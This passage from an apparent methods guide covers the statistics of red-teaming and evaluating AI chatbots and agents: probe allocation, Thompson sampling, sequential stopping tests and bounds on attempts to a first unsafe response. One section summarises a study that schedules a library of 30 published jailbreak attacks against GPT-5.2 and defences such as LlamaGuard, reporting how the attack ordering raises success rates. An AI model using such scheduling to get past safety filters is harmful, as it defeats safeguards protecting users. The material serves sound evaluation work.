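| 8 | 12 | 20 | 13.2% | 5.9% |
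| 16 | 20 | 12 | 18.1% | 9.1% |
| 36 | 40 | 6 | 25.9% | 16.5% |
| 236 | 240 | 1 | 53.6% | 46.4% |

A probe at intensity 36 is nearly three times as likely to hit as one at intensity 4, but it uses five times as much of the budget. A budget that covers thirty probes at intensity 4 covers only six at 36, and those six are more than three times as likely to all miss. With the lightest probes, however, too much of the budget goes to set-up. The evaluator doesn't need to know exactly how the chance of a hit changes with intensity, because using half or double the best intensity raises the chance that every probe misses by only one percentage point.

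At the best intensity, one more unit of effort adds as much hazard as the probe has averaged per unit of cost, including set-up. In the example, both rates are 0.0125 per unit of cost at x = 4. Beyond that point, the evaluator gains more by starting a new probe than by extending the current one. A higher set-up cost raises the best intensity. If the set-up cost were 16 instead of 4, the best intensity would also be 16. With no set-up cost, the lightest possible probe would be best.

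A single heavy probe is best if H grows in proportion to x or faster. For example, if H(x) = 0.025x, which gives the same hazard as before at x = 4, the ratio H(x)/c(x) is 0.025x/(4 + x) and keeps rising with x. Thirty probes at 4 all fail 5.0% of the time, but one probe at 236 fails only 0.3% of the time. When H is proportional to x, a probe that has failed so far is as likely as ever to succeed with the next unit of effort, so starting a new probe only uses more of the budget on set-up. Faster growth is plausible for tasks that need long preparation, such as mapping a network before breaking into it. Evaluators can check which case applies by calculating H(x) from recorded runs, as minus the logarithm of the share still unbroken on the discovery curve.

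The calculation is too optimistic if the probes can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has a defence that stops this type of attack every time, and that otherwise each probe at intensity 4 has a 19% chance of a hit. The average chance of a hit is still 9.5% per probe, as in the table. But the chance that all thirty probes miss rises from 5.0% to 50.1%, and using three hundred would barely reduce it.

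More probes of the same type cannot solve this problem, but adding a second type of attack can help. If the second type has the same hit rate and an independent 50% chance of meeting a complete defence, fifteen probes of each type miss everything only 27% of the time. An evaluator who doubts that the probes are independent should therefore use H(x)/c(x) to set the intensity of each type of attack, but also split the budget between several types.

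### Moving effort to the highest return

Search planners face a similar choice when they look for a missing ship or aircraft. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes their standard rule, which is to put each new unit of effort wherever the rate of return is currently highest. As a search of one area keeps finding nothing, the rate of return there falls until it equals the rate in another area.

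Suppose the insurer's chatbot has a weakness on exactly one kind of claim. The evaluator assigns a probability of 60% to dental, 30% to flood damage and 10% to stolen phones, and each conversation on the right kind has a 10% chance of a hit. The return on another conversation about a kind of claim is its starting probability times 10%, multiplied by 0.9 for every miss so far on that kind. The evaluator always picks the kind with the highest return, so the first seven conversations are all about dental claims. The evaluator then mostly alternates between dental and flood claims, and first tries stolen phones after 29 misses. This schedule has a 73% chance of finding the weakness within 30 conversations, compared with 65% for ten conversations on each kind.

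The evaluator does not need to know the total budget at the start. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), a study of the search for the missing airliner MH370, cites Koopman's result on the optimal division of search effort. A planner who receives extra effort later, and divides it using updated probabilities, is as likely to succeed as one who planned for the full amount from the beginning. If some targets take more of the budget to probe than others, the evaluator divides each target's return by the amount its probe uses.

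This rule needs reasonable starting probabilities and known hit rates. Most evaluators have to learn the hit rates while they spend the budget, so they have to use each probe both to look for a failure and to improve their estimates.

### Thompson sampling

In *Thompson sampling*, which W. R. Thompson published in 1933, the evaluator picks each target with a probability equal to the chance that it has the highest hit rate, given the results so far. The evaluator represents beliefs about each target's hit rate with a Beta distribution.

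1. Give every target a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 1, under which all hit rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely.
2. Draw one random number from each target's distribution.
3. Probe the target with the highest number.
4. After a hit, add 1 to that target's a. After a miss, add 1 to its b.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose dental claims have produced two hits in five conversations, flood claims none in five, and nobody has tried phone claims yet. The distributions are Beta(3, 4), Beta(1, 6) and Beta(1, 1), with means of 43%, 14% and 50%. The next conversation has a 56% chance of being about phone claims, a 41% chance of being about dental claims and a 3% chance of being about flood claims. If five conversations about phone claims all miss, the chance that dental claims are chosen next rises to 84%, and flood and phone claims have an 8% chance each.

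The method explores a lot while the distributions are wide and less as they narrow. It never rules out a target, so a few early misses on flood claims don't permanently end the testing of floods. An evaluator who cares more about some failures than others can multiply each random number by an impact score before comparing the results. A flood promise that costs the insurer five times as much as a phone promise would then be selected even with a much lower random number.

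### Seventy scenarios and fifty trials

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this method on an airline's customer-service agent. They had 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios, which included bookings, cancellations and payments. Whenever a schedule chose a scenario, they revealed one of its recorded results instead of running the agent again. They replayed each schedule 30 times with the recordings in different orders.

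Each failure counted for points, from 1 for a request that only looks something up to 5 for a scenario with an irreversible action. The researchers compared each schedule with an *oracle*, an imaginary schedule chosen with every result known in advance. They also tried a version of Thompson sampling in which a statistical model predicts each scenario's failure rate from descriptive details, such as whether it involves a payment. The prediction counts as much as two extra trials.

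The simpler adaptive rule in the table picks the scenario with the highest product of impact score and observed failure rate, except that it picks at random 10% of the time. These are the shares of the oracle's points that each schedule collected:

| Schedule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
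| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with descriptions | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with descriptions collected about three and a half times as many points as uniform allocation. With 700 trials it collected only 1.2 times as many, because by then every schedule had used most of the recordings. Much of the early gain came from avoiding the 24 scenarios that never failed in the recordings. These scenarios took up 34% of the first 50 trials under uniform allocation and 2.8% under the adaptive schedule.

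The simple rule came within four points of the best schedule at 50 trials, so an evaluator with a very small budget loses little by using it. Thompson sampling did clearly better at 300 trials, probably because the simple rule explores at the same rate no matter how many results have come in. The scenario descriptions made a detectable difference only up to 100 trials.

The scoring makes the adaptive schedules look better than they are, because each repeated failure of the same scenario earns full points. The oracle scores 250 points in 50 trials by finding 50 failures worth 5 points each. A developer who wants to repair the agent learns much less from the tenth failure of one cancellation scenario than from the first failure of another, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not mean finding more varied ones.

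The study also covers only one domain and one agent, built on GPT-4o, which is an old model by 2026 standards. A replay cannot show how a live agent would respond if its environment changed during the campaign. The impact scores come from the researchers' fixed rules, so a badly chosen score would direct trials away from serious failures. The method also treats scenarios as unrelated, apart from their descriptions. If two scenarios fail because of the same cancellation policy, a failure in one should make the evaluator more suspicious of the other.

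### Thirty attacks and five attempts

The targets of Thompson sampling can also be methods of attack. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a fixed library of 30 published attacks and allows five attempts on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The schedule decides which attacks to try and in what order, and moves to the next request after a success or five failures. It can draw on three sources of information:

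- *Past success rates*, measured on 50 requests from a different benchmark.
- *A language model's ranking*, in which GPT-4o reads short descriptions of the request, the attacks and the tested model, and judges which attacks fit best.
- *Online feedback*, which is the record of what has worked on earlier requests in the same campaign.

Thompson sampling combines past success rates with new feedback by starting each attack at Beta(a, b), with a = 5p + 1 and b = 5(1 − p) + 1, where p is the attack's past success rate. An attack that worked 60% of the time starts at Beta(4, 3), as if the evaluator had already seen three successes and two failures. Real results quickly outweigh these five imaginary trials.

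The study tested GPT-5.2 on its own and with each of three added defences. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the user's real intention, SmoothLLM checks whether responses stay consistent when the prompt changes slightly, and LlamaGuard is a separate model that detects harmful content. The first figure in each cell is the share of requests broken on the first attempt, and the second is the share broken within five:

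| Information used | No added defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates | 36% / 77% | 12% / 62% | 27% / 51% | 3% / 19% |
| Past rates and ranking | 39% / 79% | 31% / 67% | 27% / 54% | 5% / 28% |
| Past rates and feedback (Thompson sampling) | 43% / 78% | 25% / 62% | 26% / 55% | 5% / 25% |
| All three | 44% / 80% | 39% / 67% | 28% / 55% | 14% / 35% |

Without an added defence, the schedule hardly affects the success rate within five attempts. The four rates differ by less than three points, which could be chance with only 100 requests. The schedule matters far more under LlamaGuard, where the attack with the highest past success rate fell out of the top ten and the one in seventh place rose to first. An evaluator who relied on the old ranking would report an ASR of 19%, while one who used all three sources would report 35% with the same attacks,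 system and number of attempts. A low ASR may therefore mean only that the evaluator tried the attacks in an outdated order.

Past rates are still the most useful information when nothing has changed. On GPT-5.2 without an added defence, the order based on past rates broke 77% of requests within five attempts. Without past rates, a random order broke 19%, the language model's ranking alone broke 55%, and Thompson sampling, which learned entirely from its own results, broke 64%. On two easier models, Thompson sampling with past rates did worse on the first attempt than following the order based on past rates (86% against 92% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 50% against 59% on Gemma-4-26B), because it spent some attempts exploring when that order was already good.

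Using all three sources cut the tokens used on attacks against GPT-5.2 from about 3,500 to 2,400 per request, but the ranking itself used nearly 12,000. About 90% of the ranking's input came from a cache, and cached input is usually much cheaper, so whether the ranking saves money overall depends on the provider's prices. For an agent run that costs hundreds of dollars, a ranking of this size would be a trivial expense.

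Feedback makes the result depend on the order of the requests. Across five orders, the share of requests that Thompson sampling broke within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and defence. Adding the language model's ranking reduced the variation to at most 2 points. An evaluator who runs Thompson sampling only once could therefore conclude that a system is weaker when the order merely favoured the attack.

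### Writing new test questions

No allocation rule can find a failure that none of the available probes would bring out. Evaluators can widen the set of targets during a campaign by having a language model write new probes based on the results so far. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) describe a method that starts from an ordinary set of test questions:

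1. Run the existing questions and save the tested model's answers and reasoning.
2. Show a second model, the evaluator agent, a sample of correct and incorrect answers.
3. Have it propose a weakness and write a new question to test it.
4. Have a judge model check that the question is valid and difficult.
5. Discard the question if it is too similar to an existing one. Otherwise, ask the tested model and repeat from step 2 with the new result.

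The judge rejected between 40% and 70% of proposals, and the similarity check removed another 20% to 50%. The similarity check keeps the questions varied and also helps prevent inflated failure counts. If the evaluator agent finds one weakness and writes twenty versions of the same question, the tested model may fail all twenty, which would count as twenty failures even though the developer has only one problem to fix.

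An evaluation with 40 questions took about a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. Questions written for a strong model generally also worked on weaker ones, so evaluators can reuse some of the work of writing them. One exception was a set of forecasting questions written for OpenAI's o1-mini, which were unexpectedly easy for much weaker models. Brown and colleagues suspect that o1-mini is a poor forecaster.

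*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines question writing with an allocation rule. The system sorts existing questions into topics and chooses the next topic by its hit rate so far plus a bonus for topics it has rarely tried. A statistical model then selects existing questions that the tested model will probably fail, and a language model writes a new question that poses the same difficulty in the chosen topic. For the insurer, a weakness on dental claims that involve two treatments could lead to a question about a flood that damaged two buildings.

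Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions written by Gemini 3 Pro, 100 per run. On school mathematics, Flash failed 7% of the questions written without guidance and 21% or 31% of the guided ones, depending on the version of the statistical model. On yes-or-no reasoning questions, it failed 30% without guidance and 26% or 33% with it, so the benefit there is doubtful. Guidance helped most where unguided questions rarely produced a failure.

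Mistakes by the question-writing model can be counted as the tested model's failures. Four of the researchers solved 80 of the generated questions themselves and found that the writer, Gemini 3 Pro, had answered eight incorrectly. On five of those eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer and was marked correct. On one, it reached the right answer through flawed reasoning and was marked wrong. In this sample, the writer's errors therefore caused more missed failures than false ones. That might not hold when the tested model is stronger than the writer.

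The best available model won't necessarily write good questions. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found only a moderate correlation (0.37) between how well a model designs tests and how well it answers them. Sets with more invalid questions also tended to be worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that repeating a trial reduces random error but not systematic bias in the judge or the writer, and that its own search is limited by its starting questions and scripts.

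Generating new tasks is most useful where the existing ones leave a gap. *SecProbe* (2026), a test of how well coding agents avoid security weaknesses, first looks for an existing task at the difficulty where it needs more evidence, and builds a new one only if none is suitable. This avoids the work of writing and checking duplicate tasks.

### From the campaign's hit rate to the true rate

When a schedule seeks out failures, its hit rate overstates the failure rate of the whole set. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's replay, the cost figures imply that about 43% of the first 50 trials failed under uniform allocation and 87% under the best adaptive schedule, although the agent and the scenarios were the same. Huang and colleagues show the same effect on existing questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 17% of the reasoning questions they picked at random and 48% of those their system picked. On mathematics,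 the figures were 7% and 30%.

The simplest fix is to reserve part of the budget for a random sample and estimate the rate from that sample alone. A plain average over a random sample is unbiased, but it can be far off when the sample is small, as Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 2%, an estimate from twenty random conversations has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the sample may well contain no failures.

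An evaluator who knows the probability with which the schedule chose each probe can use the whole campaign. Let P be the share of real use that a kind of claim accounts for, and Q the probability that the schedule chose it. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × (y₁ × P₁/Q₁ + … + yₙ × Pₙ/Qₙ),

with yᵢ as before. A hit on something that the schedule chose five times as often as customers do counts for a fifth.

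The chatbot in the earlier example handles ten equally common kinds of claim and fails only on dental claims, 20% of the time. For each conversation, the evaluator chooses a dental claim with 50% probability and divides the other 50% equally among the remaining kinds. A hundred conversations produce ten hits on average, for a raw rate of 10%. Each hit has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which brings the estimate down to the true 2%. The estimate's standard error is 0.6 percentage points, against 1.4 for a hundred conversations chosen at random. The adaptive schedule gives the better estimate here because it collects more information where the failures are.

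The weights can also make an estimate worse. In the Thompson sampling example, the next conversation had only a 3% chance of being about floods. If the three kinds of claim are equally common, a single hit on floods would count almost eleven times, and the estimate would jump. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by mixing the adaptive schedule with the pattern of real use. If the evaluator draws 20% of the conversations from real use and lets the schedule choose the rest, no weight can exceed 5. The conversations from real use also provide a random sample as a check.

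Weighting fails when a schedule gives some targets no chance of being probed. For example, a rule that always probes the target with the highest observed hit rate may never return to floods after one early miss, which leaves no later conversations to weight. The evaluator also has to record each target's selection probability before each choice. For Thompson sampling, the evaluator can estimate these probabilities by repeating the random draws a few thousand times. The formula assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of probes in advance, because choosing when to stop based on the results introduces a separate bias.

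A finite set of test questions needs a slightly different weight, because each question that the schedule uses leaves fewer to choose from. Berrada and colleagues use one that Farquhar and colleagues developed. For question m of M, from a set of N, the weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the schedule chose that question from those remaining. If it chose at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1.

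Berrada and colleagues used a language model to predict where the tested model would do badly, chose those questions more often, and then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. On text-classification tasks, the estimate's typical error was 32% lower than with the same number of random questions. A predictor with 7 billion parameters was good enough to guide the testing of a model ten times its size. The method did badly in one comparison, which they traced to many wrong labels in the data.

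An evaluator who mainly wants an estimate should concentrate less on weak spots than one who is looking for failures. The classical method, *Neyman allocation*, gives each kind of claim a share of the probes in proportion to its share of use multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. If dental claims fail 20% of the time and the other nine kinds 1%, dental claims should get 31% of the probes, whereas a search for failures would give them nearly all. The evaluator doesn't know these rates beforehand, so *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) approximates the split. Its estimates are unbiased in theory, and in its experiments they came close to those from the exact split.

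Another approach is to predict the result of every question, asked or not, and average the predictions. Huang and colleagues do this with results from earlier models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they estimated the full result to within one percentage point using 8 to 65 times fewer questions than other methods. But the earlier models have to resemble the new one. Unsuitable ones raised the error by up to a hundred times, so the system gives no estimate when it finds fewer than three similar models. The method is therefore least dependable for models that behave in new ways, which are often the ones that most need testing.

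None of these weights can convert the hit rate on newly written questions into a failure rate in use. For example, the share of customers' conversations that include a question about a flood that damaged two buildings is unknown, so the formula has no value for P. The evaluator can report such a hit as a failure that needs fixing, then check a random sample of real conversations to see how often customers ask anything like it.

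## When to stop a campaign

The formula that converts a campaign's hits into a failure rate assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of probes in advance. An evaluator who watches the results come in may prefer to stop early if the chatbot looks safe and continue if it doesn't. This can save many probes, but it raises the error rate of an ordinary statistical test above its stated level.

### Repeated looks at the results

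Suppose the insurer will release its chatbot only if a test shows that fewer than 5% of conversations lead to a forbidden promise. The evaluator draws conversations at random from real use. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the chance of no hits in 59 conversations is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An evaluator who passes the chatbot only if there are no hits in 59 conversations will therefore wrongly pass one with a 5% failure rate less than 5% of the time. A longer test can allow a few hits with the same limit on errors, for example one hit in 93 conversations or two in 124.

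Each of these tests is sound if the evaluator picks one and sticks to it. But suppose the evaluator checks the results after 59 conversations, passes the chatbot if there are no hits, and otherwise continues to 93, then 124, and so on. The table shows how often this procedure passes a chatbot that fails 5% of the time.

| Conversations so far | Hits allowed | Wrong passes if this is the only look | Wrong passes at this look or earlier |
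|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 11.7% |

After five looks, the error rate is more than twice what the evaluator would report. Each look gives the chatbot another chance to pass by luck, and the evaluator never reverses a pass. With no limit on the number of looks, the chatbot would be certain to pass eventually, although it could take an enormous number of conversations.

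Looking at the results does not bias the estimate if the evaluator always runs the planned number of conversations. Stopping because four days of access have run out does not bias it either, since the results did not influence the date. Stopping on a good result and continuing after a bad one biases the estimated failure rate downward. Stopping on a bad result has the opposite effect. For example, the evaluator who stopped at the first dental failure overestimated the dental failure rate by a factor of two on average.

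### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for quality control. It lets the evaluator check the results after every probe.

1. Choose an acceptable failure rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁.
2. Choose α, the tolerated chance of failing a system whose rate is p₀, and β, the tolerated chance of passing a system whose rate is p₁.
3. Start a score at zero. After a hit, add ln(p₁/p₀). After a probe without a hit, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.
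4. Fail the system if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and pass it if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Otherwise, run another probe and return to step 3.

The score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the results so far if the failure rate is p₁, divided by their probability if it is p₀.

Suppose the insurer accepts a failure rate of 1% but not one of 5%, and tolerates a 5% chance of either error. The bounds are then ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. A hit adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 to the score, and a conversation without a hit subtracts 0.041. Two hits in the first two conversations bring the score to 3.22 and end the test with a fail. If there are no hits, the test ends with a pass after 72 conversations. One hit cancels out about 39 conversations without one.

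The evaluator can convert the score into a simple table before the campaign begins and then only has to count.

| Hits so far | Pass at conversation | Fail if the latest hit came no later than conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
| 3 | 192 | 48 |
| 4 | 232 | 88 |

The repeated looks don't raise the error rate. Every sequence of results that ends in a fail has a score of at least 2.94, so it is at least 19 times as likely at a 5% failure rate as at 1%. The total chance of a fail, summed over these sequences, is therefore also at least 19 times as high at 5% as at 1%. Since no probability exceeds 1, the chance of failing a chatbot with a 1% rate is at most 1/19, or 5.3%, however long the test lasts. The same argument applies to passes. The exact error rates in this example are 2.9% for failing a chatbot with a 1% rate and 5.0% for passing one with a 5%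 rate.

A fixed-length test needs 181 conversations to keep both error rates within 5%. Wald's test needs about 112 on average if the true rate is 1% and about 79 if it is 5%. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer conversations on average at either of these true rates.

The savings shrink when the true rate lies between the two rates. At 2.5%, the test takes about 158 conversations on average, and nearly a third of campaigns run past 181. The evaluator should check that the budget covers a long campaign, because one that has to stop before reaching either bound produces no verdict. A chatbot with a 2.5% rate passes 54% of the time, so a pass doesn't show that the rate is as low as 1%.

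The two errors are rarely equally serious. An insurer that fears a bad release more than a delay could lower β to 1%, which raises the number of conversations needed for a clean pass from 72 to 111.

Wald's test also needs independent probes with a constant hit rate, so the evaluator has to run it on a random sample of probes rather than on those that Thompson sampling selects.

### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

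An evaluator may not want to specify an acceptable and an unacceptable rate, or may get another week of access after the campaign was supposed to end. *Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of an error across all possible stopping times, including one the evaluator chooses on the spot.

Most tests that allow repeated looks at the results work by betting against the claim being tested. The evaluator starts with one imaginary pound and bets on each result at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the money is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who rejects the claim at 20 pounds will therefore reject a true claim at most 5% of the time, regardless of the number of looks. The running total is an *e-process*, and its value at a given moment is an *e-value*.

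To test the claim that the chatbot fails in at least 5% of conversations, the evaluator can use a bet that multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042 after a conversation without a hit and by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 after a hit. After 59 conversations without a hit, the evaluator has 11 pounds, less than the 20 needed to reject the claim. The total passes 20 pounds after 73. The fixed test needed only 59, so the freedom to stop at any time requires 14 extra conversations here. In return, an evaluator who sees a hit can continue until the money recovers, and whoever takes over the campaign can start from the existing total.

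The bet uses the same likelihoods as Wald's test and needs almost the same number of conversations, but it commits the evaluator to less. The 1% in the bet is only a guess about the true rate, and the evaluator may revise it before each new conversation. A poor guess makes the money grow more slowly but doesn't raise the error rate.

A *confidence sequence* does the same for estimates. It gives a new range for the failure rate after every probe, and with, say, 95% probability, every one of these ranges contains the true rate. One way to build it is to place a separate bet against each possible failure rate and keep the rates whose bets have not yet reached 20 pounds. The evaluator can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

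Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *CELEUS* (2026) combines an e-process with the selection of informative test questions. It fixes the model before drawing the questions and calculates easily computed approximate scores for them in advance, so the evaluator needs true results for only some. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how soon different betting methods stop in five simulated settings. The work closest to red-teaming is *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), which develops tests for auditors who choose their probes adaptively. It argues that classical tests require too many assumptions about how the data arise, and that no earlier e-value method covered such targeted audits.

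Anytime validity solves only the problem of when to stop. A conclusion about all customers still needs a random sample or suitable weights.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator who wants to know how well a model does, without a threshold to compare it with, has a natural reason to stop once the answer is precise. AISI's tool optstop automates this decision. It calculates a *credible interval*, the range in which the model's success rate lies with a chosen probability (97% by default) given the results and some initial assumptions. A run then stops for one of two reasons:

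- *Precision.* The interval is narrower than a target, for instance 5 percentage points.
- *Stabilisation.* The interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool fits a line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero and is not becoming steeper again.

If neither happens, testing continues to the end of the planned budget.

The tool applies these rules both to single tasks and to groups of tasks, such as all the mathematics problems given to one model. The evaluator repeats each task because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The tool soon stops repeating a task that the model solves every time, but runs more trials of a task with mixed results. To produce the group estimate, it combines all the tasks in a statistical model that lets them differ in difficulty and moves estimates for tasks with few trials towards the group average. When the group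 estimate is precise enough, the tool skips the rest of the group.

The evaluator defines the groups. If all ten kinds of insurance claim form one group, the chatbot's overall failure rate of 2% may look precise long before anyone learns that all the failures involve dental claims. Separate groups would reveal this, but each would need its own trials.

Pilditch tested optstop on nine settings, each with about 200 tasks repeated ten times, for roughly 2,000 planned trials per setting. He ran every trial and recorded where the tool would have stopped, so he could compare the estimate at that point with the one from all the trials. The three pass-or-fail settings used GPT-3.5 Turbo on difficult mathematics problems (MATH Level 5) and GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and general knowledge (MMLU). The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WritingBench, with limits of 50,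 500 and 5,000 tokens per answer.

| Type of score | Benchmarks | Planned trials saved | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | MATH Level 5, GPQA Diamond, MMLU | 59% to 84% | 73% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | WritingBench | 57% to 92% | 75% |
| Continuous score | WritingBench | 93% to 97% | 95% |

The early estimates differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 points at most. Continuous scores saved the most because each one carries more information than a pass or fail. A chatbot evaluator could therefore rate how close each answer comes to making a forbidden promise.

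These savings depend on how many trials were originally planned, and AISI cautions that a leaner design may save less. The GPQA Diamond run, for example, stopped after 815 of 1,980 trials. Had Pilditch planned four repetitions per question instead of ten, the total would have been 792, and optstop would probably have saved nothing. He also found that on the pass-or-fail tests, plain averages from a fixed number of trials, set to the number optstop had used, came within 1.7 percentage points of the full result. Much of the benefit therefore comes from not running more trials than necessary. Optstop helps by finding the right number during the run, which nobody could have known beforehand.

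Pilditch defends repeated looks with the *stopping rule principle* that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the initial assumptions and the data. If an evaluator initially considers all failure rates equally likely and then sees 59 conversations without a hit, the probability that the rate is below 5% is 95.4%, whatever the evaluator would have done after a hit. This is compatible with the 11.7% error rate in the example with five looks, because the Bayesian figure averages over all the chatbots the evaluator considered possible, while the error rate describes a single chatbot that fails 5% of the time. A regulator who wants to know how often bad chatbots pass needs the error rate.

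Pilditch's simulations show this distinction. When tasks varied moderately in difficulty, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He stresses that optstop guarantees the interval's width, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the interval contains the true value. An evaluator who needs the stronger guarantee should use a confidence sequence and accept a longer campaign.

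The tool also assumes that the tasks come in random order and that the model doesn't change. Pilditch warns that choosing tasks adaptively may invalidate the stopping decisions, so optstop and Thompson sampling shouldn't share a sample. Evaluators can try the tool without risk by applying it to finished results or, as Pilditch did, by running it in the background of a full evaluation.

### Extra data when successes are rare

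A precision rule is riskiest when successes are rare, because a long run of failures to complete a dangerous task produces a narrow interval near zero, even though a single success could be the most important result of the evaluation. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 percentage points effectively becomes 1. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

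Pilditch checked this safeguard on simulated data in which 0.65% of trials succeeded. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the success rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is 46% in 120 trials and 0.3% in 910.

For this experiment he raised the safeguard's threshold from 1% to 10% to make sure the safeguard was active. With the default threshold, an early estimate of 2.7% would apparently have been too high to trigger it, and the run might have stopped at 120 trials. An evaluator looking for rare capabilities should raise the threshold too.

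The safeguard also applies only to low scores, because Pilditch considers rare failures at a task the model can clearly do less important than rare successes at a task it seemingly can't. For a red team, the rare failures matter more. If the insurer's evaluator scores each safe conversation as 1, the chatbot gets about 98% and the safeguard doesn't activate. Scoring each forbidden promise as 1 instead lowers the score to about 2%, which activates the safeguard if the threshold is higher than that.

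### Bounds on the number of attempts

Wald's test and optstop determine when to end a series of probes. An evaluator must also decide when to end a single probe, because long conversations or agent runs can use most of the budget. The discovery curve estimates how many cases break within a given number of attempts, but it doesn't predict how many attempts it will take to break a particular new prompt.

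Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict for each prompt a number of attempts that the model will probably survive. With a coverage of 90%, the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the predicted attempt for 90% of new prompts. The method has four steps:

1. Use some of the prompts to train a model that predicts the time to the first hit.
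2. Give each remaining prompt a random limit on the number of attempts, with probabilities that depend only on the prompt and keep the expected total within the budget.
3. Run each prompt until a hit or its limit.
4. Estimate how often the first hit comes before the predicted bound, and adjust the bounds until this happens for at most 10% of prompts.

Only prompts whose limit reached the bound count toward the estimate in step 4, so each one must also represent prompts with lower limits. Suppose the proposed bound is 20 attempts for every prompt, and the evaluator gives 25 of 100 prompts, chosen at random, a limit that high. Each of the 25 then counts four times. If two of them produce a hit before attempt 20, the estimated error rate is 2 × 4/100 = 8%, and the evaluator can keep the bound. If three do, the estimate is 12%, and the evaluator has to lower the bound.

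The attempts on one prompt don't have to be independent, so the method also suits an attacker who learns from each refusal. But the prompts must be a random sample from the same source as the new prompts, and the limit on attempts for each prompt must not depend on the model's responses. An evaluator who extends conversations in which the attack seems about to succeed breaks the second condition.

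Limits that rarely reach the bound save attempts but create large weights, which weaken the guarantee. With 1,000 prompts in step 2, a largest weight of 4 and a 5% risk of an unrepresentative sample, Davidov and colleagues' theorem lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 57%. Actual coverage may be much higher than this worst case. They choose the limits to keep the weights small, and report more informative bounds than simpler methods gave on Llama 3.2, a small open model. Still, an evaluator who has tested only a few hundred prompts shouldn't report 90% coverage as guaranteed.

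*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) studies multi-turn conversations and introduces DAPRO, a method that allocates the budget dynamically. A later method, PROBE, instead predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an agent needs to complete a task (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, 2026). PROBE updates its predictions as tasks arrive one after another.

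Lotan and colleagues consider an organisation whose employees sometimes stop an agent before it has finished. To find out how long these tasks would have taken, the organisation can continue some of the runs in a sandbox. PROBE sets the probability of continuing each run. A selected run continues until it succeeds or reaches the predicted bound, and the others get no further steps. If there is no earlier work to build on, the budget averages 25 steps per task, and the bound is 50 steps, PROBE can run half of such tasks, and each one that exceeds the bound counts twice. Overruns raise future bounds, and successes within the bound lower them. Within the budget, PROBE uses the probability predicted to bring the coverage closest to the target, and it can save unused steps for later tasks.

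Experiments tested PROBE on software repairs, searches for medical documents and instruction-following, with a target of 90% coverage. The document and instruction-following experiments ran for 1,000 tasks, with a budget of 25 steps per task. In the software and document experiments, which compared coverage, uncorrected predictions were too optimistic, a simpler correction made the bounds unnecessarily high, and PROBE came close to 90% with lower bounds. Coverage is averaged over the whole stream of tasks, so it could be much lower for one type of task, and a faulty judge of success would invalidate it.

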